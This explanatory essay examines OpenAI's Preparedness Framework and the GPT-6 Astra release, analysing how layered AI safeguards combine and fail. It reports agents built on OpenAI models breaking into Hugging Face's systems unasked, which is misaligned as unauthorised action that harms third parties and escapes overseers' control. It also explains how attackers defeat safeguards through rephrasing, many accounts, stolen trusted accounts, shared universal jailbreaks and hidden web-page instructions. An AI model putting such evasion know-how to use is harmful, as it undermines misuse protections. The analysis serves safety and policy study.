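# Whether Layered Safeguards Are Enough to Release AI Models with High or Critical Biological and Cyber Capabilities

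## Capability thresholds and the decision to release a model

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help cause mass harm, above all in biology and computer security. A developer that finds such an ability can hold the model back or release it behind safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests or checking who its users are. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. That put Astra at Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The company released it because it judged the safeguards around the model to be enough.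 Whether several safeguards, placed one behind another, can be enough is a question for models at both Critical and the lower level, High, but for OpenAI the question about Critical models was hypothetical until Astra.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do once a model has them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gives an early description of this approach, which it calls "responsible capability scaling". The developer sets risk thresholds, commits to specific measures at each, and is prepared to pause if those measures are not in place. These commitments need to be made early because a company with a finished model and several competitors has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is safe. Other developers have since published such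 frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features they share, including conditions for halting development and a commitment to tests that do not underestimate the model's capabilities.

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. A third is on the way, though nobody outside the company seems to have a date for it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* attributed the rewrite to models approaching or crossing thresholds that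 OpenAI had first outlined in a text dating largely from 2023.

OpenAI's 1 September announcement of Astra's rating still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" to codify newer practices. The safety posts listed in OpenAI's newsroom from 7 October to 9 November 2026 include no new version. The April 2025 definitions are therefore the latest published ones, and OpenAI applied them to Astra.

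OpenAI's separate but similarly named *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit new legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

### Severe harm, and the two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ransomware that closes one hospital for a week may well kill patients but would fall far below this threshold. OpenAI addresses smaller harms like this through its other safety work.

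OpenAI sets thresholds for an area of capability if it meets five conditions. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability and trace a plausible path from it to a harm. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. OpenAI currently tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research.

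Each field has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which roughly means that many more people could cause harm that a few can already cause. A model at Critical opens a new kind of route, with "no ready precedent", so that, loosely speaking, someone could cause severe harm that nobody could cause before.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model would be just below the threshold if it explained textbook biology clearly and summarised papers well, but its user still got stuck in the laboratory at the same points as a student with a search engine in 2021. It would be just above if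 it could work out from the user's description why the work had failed, and so help the user achieve a result otherwise out of reach. Because the baseline stays at 2021, a new model does not fall below the threshold merely because last year's models were nearly as helpful.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for biology in either of two ways. It may enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the top danger class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or, when connected to laboratory equipment, it may complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A model that only saves an expert months of work on something the expert could have done anyway, and still needs a person to do the laboratory work, is below the threshold. OpenAI says that capabilities at the Critical level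 could lead to millions of deaths, with few defences available to society.

OpenAI rated Astra High for biological capability. Notebookcheck, a technology site, took this to mean that Astra cannot yet create a novel deadly virus entirely on its own. That covers only half of the definition of Critical, since a model that relied on an expert throughout could also meet it.

A model reaches the **High threshold in cybersecurity** if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model falls below the threshold if it writes pieces of attack code but a skilled person must still plan the operation and join the pieces together, because the attacker can then run only as many operations as there are skilled people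 to run them. When the model can join the pieces itself, the limit becomes the attacker's computing budget.

**Cybersecurity, Critical.** A model reaches this threshold if it has either of two abilities. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity, and build working exploits for them, in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. Its successor, Astra, crossed the Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks on both.

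OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by a "holistic judgment" that draws on more than test scores. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. For its automated tests, it sets scores in advance that indicate a threshold may be near. If the results leave doubt, it can order what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. It treats every result as a lower bound, since users tend to find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The judgment on Astra took most of a month. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September that it believed Astra had reached that level.

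### What each threshold obliges OpenAI to do

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. It must also protect the model from theft while developing it. Before its own staff use a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale, OpenAI must also have safeguards against harm that the model might do by itself.

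At the Critical threshold, safeguards must already keep the risk down during development, whether or not the company ever plans a release. For example, a model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous before release because an intruder could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could attack the company's own infrastructure. For both biology and cybersecurity, the 2025 text also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

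The 2025 text does not contain that standard. Its appendix illustrates suitable safeguards only for High. OpenAI wrote at the time that it possessed no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one, but Astra arrived first. The company stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements for that run were in place. Smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. Whether this satisfies the rule depends on how one reads "halt" and "specified". On a strict reading it does not, because the rule requires a standard before development, and OpenAI wrote its requirements while part of the work continued.

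The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same test that applies to a High model. The duties apply earlier for a Critical model, and the test is presumably harder to pass.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Such a release would already have raised the danger in the world, and OpenAI's restraint would do less to reduce it. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

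### From "medium or below" to "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a quite different rule, which allowed the company to release a model only if its risk score after mitigation was "medium" or below. OpenAI determined that score by rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards switched on. A model that could explain something dangerous but had learned to refuse would do badly on the second round and so receive a lower risk score.

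OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in the change log of the 2025 version. A fixed set of test questions shows whether a model refuses those questions as written, but shows little about how it would respond to an adversary who rephrases a request forty times. The 2025 version splits the old score in two. OpenAI first measures what the model can do without its refusals, then assesses each safeguard separately by attacking it. The company also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said played no part in how it worked.

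OpenAI also writes in the change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The framework lists removing dangerous knowledge from a model as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI's position is that this is usually unnecessary. The model can keep its full ability as long as other safeguards prevent people from misusing it and keep the model itself within set limits. OpenAI later took this approach with Astra, keeping its cyber ability and restricting who could use the most advanced part of it.

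OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the update brought "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising risk means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, found the new structure more sensible and credited the framework for its attention to harm by misaligned models inside the company. But it noted that the sections on safeguards do not specify the level of assurance OpenAI must reach, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Both assessments can be right. The update improved on the 2023 rule's poor method for telling whether a model was under the ceiling, but it also replaced a ceiling that an outsider could name with a judgement about what is sufficient.

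### Who decides

OpenAI staff first gather the test results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads it and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards meant to prevent each one, and the evidence that those safeguards work. It also estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release.

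OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It may decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse a decision where necessary, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Outside experts and testers can take part at OpenAI's discretion.

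Only OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive, and it acts after the decision has been made. Everyone who must approve a release beforehand works for the company or answers to someone who does, which is normal in industries without a licensing authority. Outsiders who want to know whether the safeguards are sufficient therefore depend on what OpenAI publishes, and the framework lets the company redact or summarise those disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.

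Shortly before the Astra decision, at the end of July 2026, OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which assessed severe risks from its models, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which relays a Financial Times report. The company moved the team's work on biology and cybersecurity into existing teams. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI, while the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left around the same time. The Safety Advisory Group remained in place. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews at each stage from training to release and wrote that the group "may" review the resulting determinations. That wording is looser than the 2025 framework's, though a blog post need not be as exact.

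### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risks at about the same point as OpenAI. Its CB-1 level covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets them separately for each field of risk, at points where a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It uses "critical" for every such threshold, whereas OpenAI uses the word only for its upper one. Ratings from different companies are therefore hard to compare, and METR cautions that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk.

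InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for shared industry standards. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set capability limit. Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

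### Misuse and unauthorised action

OpenAI plans separately for two ways a capable model can lead to severe harm. The first is misuse, where a person causes harm with the model's help, such as when a criminal gets it to write an exploit or a would-be poisoner gets it to solve a laboratory problem. The second is unauthorised action, where the model does something harmful or forbidden that nobody asked it to do. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models were working on a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI usually calls a model that acts this way "misaligned".

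The two can overlap. For example, someone may hijack another person's agent by hiding instructions in a web page. OpenAI groups a model subverted by an adversary with misaligned models, which makes sense from the defender's side because the account holder is innocent and the defender needs to stop the agent.

The distinction between misuse and unauthorised action by the model matters because a safeguard can be strong against one and useless against the other. Against misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before the harm grows too large, or that the people with access will not misuse it. Checking customers' identities supports the last argument but does not stop an agent from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer. Against unauthorised action, the company must instead argue that the model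 cannot act on its own, that it keeps to human values or to its instructions, that people and other programs monitoring it will intervene, or that the system gives it no way to do damage.

Misuse by outsiders begins with release, but unauthorised action by a model can begin in training, as soon as the model has access to tools and a network. This is a large part of why OpenAI's duties at Critical start during development. For Astra, the company accepted that it had to cover both risks, before release as well as after. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might slow or stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

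In the 2025 text, OpenAI asks that "one or more" of the arguments listed for a route sufficiently address every plausible known path to severe harm. Read literally, this requires only one good argument per path, for instance that the model reliably refuses. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing a more demanding approach, defence in depth, which places several safeguards on the same path so that harm can occur only if all of them fail.

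## How layers of safeguards combine, and how they fail together

### From nuclear power to AI

AI developers took the idea of defence in depth from older fields, mainly nuclear power and computer security. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes how nuclear engineers developed it. They began with physical barriers between the radioactive material and the outside world. Because barriers can break, they added equipment and procedures to protect them. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, they put more work into limiting the damage if a severe accident happened despite these protections.

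The result was five levels of defence. Cautious design and good construction keep the plant in normal operation, and control systems correct any departures from it. If those fail, dedicated safety systems take over. If an accident still gets worse, the operators try to contain it, and as a last resort the emergency services protect people outside the plant.

The advisers put prevention first, because a plant generally performs worse and less predictably once it leaves normal operation. They called the independence of the levels "a key element", since a failure at one level should not spread to the next. They also rejected the argument that a plant with five levels of protection can keep running while one of them is missing. In 2024 the IAEA's advisers again described defence in depth as a fundamental principle for every type of nuclear installation.

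Computer security applies the same principle to break-ins. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to protect its own systems with guarded data centres, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption, so that an intruder who gets past one barrier meets another. The main difference from a power station is that pumps mostly fail because they wear out, while network defences often fail because someone is working to defeat them.

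Defence in depth is usually pictured as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, a model developed by the British psychologist James Reason. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces it to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason added holes. Rob Lee suggested the cheese a few years later, and *Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented the model to doctors. Each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness, and the holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

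Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are mistakes and violations by people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and can go unnoticed for years. Latent conditions can be more dangerous to a layered system, because one poor management decision, such as cutting the maintenance budget, can open holes in several slices.

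### The layers on a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can intervene at several points. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) explains why OpenAI wants to use more than one of them. Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity rely on much the same knowledge, so the company cannot rely on withholding knowledge alone or on vetting users alone. OpenAI also concedes that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without badly hampering defensive work.

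A developer can first limit who may send requests. An ordinary account may need little more than an email address and a payment card. Under trusted access, the developer checks a user's identity and purpose before unlocking stronger capabilities. These checks keep out people who will not give their names, make the rest traceable, and make it harder for a banned user to return. They are much weaker evidence of what a person intends. A security researcher with a real employer can go beyond the work the employer agreed to, and a criminal can steal the researcher's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both among the threats it describes. A stolen trusted account is also more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one, because the developer has relaxed some of the other safeguards for it.

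Refusal training applies once a request reaches the model. The developer trains the model on forbidden requests until it reliably declines them or gives a harmless partial answer, and includes known tricks in the training so that the model resists those too. This stops plain requests and many disguised ones. But the model usually has only the current conversation to go on. It cannot check whether the server a user wants to test belongs to that user, and it may help with ten harmless-looking pieces of a project whose purpose would be obvious if they were seen together. Information from elsewhere in the system can partly make up for this. For example, OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it rates as higher risk.

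Classifiers are separate programs that monitor the model's use. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer, ideally before the user does. An activation classifier reads the numbers the model computes as it processes text, because a dangerous subject may leave a recognisable pattern there even when the wording looks innocent. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. When a classifier flags something, the system can block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model, or refer the case for enforcement, which may involve human reviewers.

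A classifier can stop a harmful answer even after a jailbreak has defeated the model's refusals. It works less well where harmful and legitimate requests look alike, and making it stricter means flagging more legitimate requests. In a hypothetical case where ten of every million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms, more than a hundred for each malicious request it catches. Developers have to choose between annoying many customers and missing some attackers, which is a large part of why every layer misses some attacks.

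After the model has answered, the developer can review an account's activity over days or weeks. This review is the safeguard most likely to detect a user who splits a project into harmless-looking pieces or keeps testing the limits. But it covers only activity the developer can connect, and a user who spreads the work over several accounts, or over several companies' models, leaves only part of it in each place. The review may also come too late to stop a user who needs only one answer.

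The last measures are banning the accounts of known abusers and repairing the weaknesses they found. Neither takes back an answer the user already has, and a ban does little if the same person can quickly open another account. In its framework, OpenAI suggests ways to test both measures, including how many accounts red-teamers can create without detection and how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

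### Prevention, detection and the loss of both

Some of these safeguards, such as access checks and refusals, prevent harmful help from reaching a user. Others detect that harmful help has reached a user and limit what follows, which is mostly what account review does. A classifier can do either, depending on whether it blocks the answer or only records a warning for someone to read later.

Detection is more useful when the harm takes longer to prepare. At the High threshold for biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps of laboratory work. If so, monitors have many chances to notice, and a ban halfway through still does some good. But a user who gets a finished exploit for a computer system keeps it even if the developer bans the account an hour later. The developer could still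 warn the owners of the vulnerable software, but only if it knows what the model produced.

Someone also has to act on what a safeguard detects. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the barriers protecting a nuclear site from intruders are not independent layers. Each one detects or delays an intruder, which helps only if a response follows. A hosted model can have the same problem. If three excellent monitors all send their warnings to one small team, they will fail together when that team is overwhelmed.

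Releasing a model's weights removes nearly all of these layers. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model privately. The developer then has no account to check, review or ban. It can supply classifiers along with the weights but cannot make anyone use them, and it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Refusal training remains in the weights, but users can undo it by training the model further. OpenAI's framework therefore suggests including such further training in capability tests if the company plans to release weights.

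A developer might still partly protect released weights by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. Even then, a user who has that material may be able to train the model on it. Stealing the weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that the thief may keep the copy private. Every other layer on a hosted model therefore depends on the security of the weights.

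### The arithmetic of independent layers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that, for generative AI, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The basic calculation is simple. All the figures in it and in the variations below are invented.

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful attempts that it fails to stop. Suppose a system has three layers, which miss 10%, 10% and 20% of attempts. Suppose also that they fail independently, meaning that an attempt that has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other attempt to beat the next. The share that gets past all three is then:

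0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%

None of the three layers is impressive alone, but together they stop 499 attempts in 500. Defence in depth is attractive mainly because a developer that cannot build one nearly perfect safeguard may still be able to build several mediocre ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) includes an example in which multiplying the layers' failure probabilities brings the chance of total failure down to one in ten billion. Like the three-layer calculation, that example assumes the layers fail independently, and its result is only as reliable as that assumption.

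### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. The IAEA's advisers gave fires, floods and earthquakes as examples, since each can both start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the external power supply, and the tsunami that followed knocked out nearly all the backup generators. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* says the accident raised questions about how effective defence in depth is and whether plants could apply it better.

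Safeguards on an AI model can share a weakness in less visible ways. If a developer's written policy leaves out some dangerous technique, the company will probably not train the model to refuse it or the classifiers to flag it, and human reviewers will have no instruction to look for it. This omission is what Reason calls a latent condition, and it leaves the same gap in every layer. Similarly, if the model and its classifiers learned from the same examples, a request unlike those examples may get past both. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers and offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards", an attempt to avoid this problem.

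If 5% of attempts exploit a weakness shared by all three layers in the previous example, those attempts all succeed. The layers still let through 0.2% of the other 95%, which is 0.19% of all attempts. In total, 5.19% of attempts get through, about 26 times as many as with independent layers.

In general, if c is the share of attempts that exploit the common weakness and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the miss rates for all other attempts, the share that gets through is:

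c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

When the layers are otherwise good, nearly all of the total comes from c. This affects where a developer should spend its effort, as variations on the example show.

| Change to the three-layer system | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.19% |
| Halve the weakest layer's miss rate, from 20% to 10%, for ordinary attempts | 5.10% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% of ordinary attempts but has the same shared weakness | 5.02% |
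| Halve the share of attempts that exploit the weakness, from 5% to 2.5% | 2.70% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 10% of all attempts, without the shared weakness | 0.52% |

The two additional layers in the table perform equally well on ordinary attempts, but one barely reduces the total while the other cuts it by 90%.

Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this. In the original example, a tester would measure miss rates of 14.5%, 14.5% and 24%, because the shared weakness counts against each layer. Multiplying those rates gives about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. The tester would have to attack the complete system to measure the true rate.

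There is some evidence that real safeguards are correlated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports tests of seven defences against jailbreaks and concludes that they were not independent. Much of the correlation seems to arise because some forbidden requests are easier than others to get a model to answer, whatever defence is in place. These differences between requests accounted for 71% or 83% of the association between pairs of defences, depending on the statistical method. The experiment could not show whether particular combinations of mechanisms increased the correlation, but it suggests that building each safeguard differently would remove only part of it.

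The same experiment gives a reason to distrust a single test result. One defence cut an automated attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the budget succeeded against the same defence 19% of the time. A safeguard's miss rate depends on the attack used, which the developer doesn't get to choose.

### Attackers who try again

In the favourable case, where the layers are independent, the 0.2% success rate applies to a single attempt. If nobody punishes failure, an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

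Bans change this. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 20% chance of a ban. An account then lasts for about five attempts on average, and its chance of succeeding before the ban is:

0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.20), or about 1%

That is a large improvement on 63%, but it applies to one account. An attacker with 100 accounts and five attempts on each gets about 500 attempts, which brings the odds back to 63%. The bans force the attacker to use more accounts without changing the odds of each attempt.

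How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to get an account. Someone can open 100 accounts in an afternoon if each needs only an email address. Requiring a verified identity and an employer's confirmation for each account would put 100 out of reach for most people, though perhaps not for an intelligence service. Identity checks and bans therefore protect far more together than either does alone, an argument for layering that simply multiplying miss rates leaves out.

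These calculations still assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. That suits a pump that fails at random, but a person trying to defeat a safeguard learns from failure. An attacker can abandon an approach that never works and concentrate on one that nearly did. The chance of success may therefore rise from one attempt to the next, and the attacker may need fewer than 500 attempts.

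An average success rate of 0.2% can also mean either that every attempt has the same small chance of working, or that one attempt in 500 uses a method that always works and the rest are almost all bound to fail. In the second case, an attacker who has the method would succeed immediately, while one without it could keep trying and failing all year. Developers need to know which case they are in, and they can't learn that from the average. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra partly addresses this. It uses attackers that adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts.

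A universal jailbreak is a method that always or almost always works for most forbidden requests in a field. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate pieces of forbidden help. Without a universal jailbreak, and using the figures above, each piece takes about 500 attempts and gets about 100 accounts banned. The whole project takes about 5,000 attempts and gets about 1,000 accounts banned, which a developer would very likely notice. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to find a working method only once, and the other nine pieces may take one attempt each.

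Sharing a jailbreak increases the risk further, because other people can use it without having to find it themselves. If the finder posts it online, a thousand people who would each have failed on their own can all succeed on the same evening. Calculating each attacker's chances separately then makes little sense, because they all depend on whether that one jailbreak still works. This is presumably why OpenAI prioritizes broadly reusable attacks. It also tracks narrower ones that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

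Research has shown that attackers can defeat layers of safeguards one after another. Developers have three main responses, each of which makes the safeguards more likely to hold under certain conditions.

### Diversity, concealment and repair

The most direct response is to make the layers different, so that a trick that works on one is unlikely to work on the next. A developer can train refusals and classifiers on separate data, or combine a program that reads text with one that reads the model's internal activity. It can also add safeguards that do not depend on the content of a request, such as identity checks. These are probably the best candidates for the independent fourth layer in the table, because rewording a request does not help an attacker pass them. One weakness is that someone who steals a trusted user's account may get around several content safeguards at once if the developer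 has relaxed them for trusted users.

A developer can also make attacks harder by concealing which layer blocked a request. A thief can open a combination lock with three ten-digit dials in at most 30 tries if it clicks whenever one dial is right, but may need 1,000 if it gives no sign until all three are right. Similarly, an attacker who gets the same refusal from every layer has trouble telling whether an attempt got past any of them, and so has to defeat them all at once.

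But concealment means that a legitimate user whose work is stopped gets no useful explanation. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards also omits details that could help attackers. Some of that secrecy is clearly justified, but it prevents the public from checking for shared weaknesses, which are the most likely reason for the developer's own estimate to be wrong.

Fixing a jailbreak quickly limits how long it remains useful. OpenAI describes a rapid-response programme that investigates new findings day and night, and it retests each model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods so that old weaknesses do not return. How quickly a developer needs to respond depends on the harm. If a biological project needs 30 days of help and the developer closes the jailbreak after two, the user loses most of that help, but two days could be long enough to get a working cyber exploit.

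Developers also can't start fixing a problem until they learn of it. A jailbreak that spreads widely online is dangerous only briefly, because the developer can find it there too. One that a small group keeps to itself reaches far fewer people but may work for months, especially if the group uses it sparingly. Account review is the layer most likely to catch such a group, but it has the least evidence when the group makes only a few requests.

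## What "sufficient" means and what would count as evidence

OpenAI's test for releasing a dangerous model is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The test sets no maximum for the chance of a disaster per year or for expected deaths. OpenAI does ask its staff to choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works and a numerical threshold it must reach. But passing each threshold does not show how much risk remains when the safeguards are combined, so the Safety Advisory Group has to judge that. In November 2026, OpenAI still described the decision as a judgement about whether the combined protections are "sufficient".

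### An illustrative sum

An example with invented figures shows what a number would have to contain. Suppose that ten people or groups a year make a serious attempt to cause mass death. Without the model, each has a 0.1% chance of success. With the model's full help, each has a 1% chance. Released with no safeguards, the model would add:

10 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.09 events a year

That is about one every 11 years. Now suppose that the safeguards fail against 5% of these attempts, and that an attacker gets full help when they fail and none when they hold. The model then adds:

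0.09 × 0.05 = 0.0045 events a year

That is about one event every 222 years. If each event kills 10,000 people, the release causes 45 expected deaths a year. In practice, most years would have no deaths, and a year with an event would have 10,000.

If each event killed a million people, the same safeguards would leave 4,500 expected deaths a year. To bring that back down to 45, the developer would have to cut the failure rate a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%. This is the simplest reason to demand more of safeguards at the Critical threshold for biology, where OpenAI speaks of millions of deaths. Even a hundredfold cut may be too little, since a society can probably recover more easily from a hundred smaller disasters spread over centuries than from one that kills a million people at once.

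Nobody knows any of the inputs with much confidence. No reliable count of serious attempts exists, partly because people who give up early leave little trace. Estimates of how likely an attempt is to succeed rest on a few historical cases and on experiments that stop well short of building a real weapon. The developer can test how often its safeguards fail, but only against the attackers it can recruit. The number of deaths depends on the weapon and on how quickly other people respond. The model might also increase the number of attempts, because people who would otherwise have thought the project hopeless might decide to try.

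Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, it also multiplies their errors. If the number of attempts, the added chance of success and the failure rate could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the 45 expected deaths could be anywhere from about 2 to about 1,200.

### Three possible standards

A developer or regulator could set an absolute limit, such as ten expected deaths a year, and forbid any release above it. The model in the example would fail. Outsiders can check a company's claim against a limit like this, which they cannot do with the word "sufficiently". But when plausible estimates range from 2 to 1,200 deaths a year, a company that wants to release its model can probably find defensible inputs that put its estimate below the limit.

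British safety law instead requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly out of proportion to the risk it would remove. Under this test, whether 45 expected deaths a year is acceptable depends on what else the developer could do. If another monitor would halve the failure rate for a few million dollars a year, the developer would have to add it, because it would prevent 22.5 expected deaths a year. But the developer might not have to refuse every question about biology, even if that were the only remaining way to reduce the risk.

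On its own, this test would permit a very dangerous release if nobody knew how to make it safer. British regulators therefore also set a limit above which they will not tolerate a risk, whatever it would cost to reduce. A developer that applied only the "reasonably practicable" test to a Critical model could meet it and still release a model that it should not.

Another approach is to count only marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to that from models and tools already available. OpenAI's wording partly reflects all these standards. "Minimize" suggests reducing the risk as far as possible, while "sufficiently" suggests that there is a point at which one may stop. The framework also directs the Safety Advisory Group to weigh the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are good enough.

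### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements when another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. It must also share information to validate that last claim. How much strict safeguards would still help after such a release depends partly on how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best hosted ones.

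The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it may look. Suppose, in the invented example, that a competitor's unprotected model already gives each attacker a 0.8% chance of success. OpenAI's model, at 1%, now adds only 0.2 percentage points. With safeguards that fail 5% of the time, it adds:

10 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.001 events a year

This is less than a quarter of the earlier figure, although neither OpenAI's model nor its safeguards have changed. If five companies each made a release that added this much, each could still say that its own contribution was small, but together they would add 0.005 events a year, more than the 0.0045 that OpenAI's model added when it was alone.

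OpenAI included the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The requirement probably slows such a race, but OpenAI could be more protective than a company with almost no safeguards and still have weak ones. Outsiders would learn from the public acknowledgement that OpenAI had lowered its requirements, but the clause does not require it to publish the risk estimate behind the decision.

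The framework therefore measures biological capability against the tools of 2021, but safeguards against the world at the time of release. A model can be highly dangerous by the 2021 baseline and add little danger by the current one, and a definition of "sufficient" has to account for both.

### What the European code asks for

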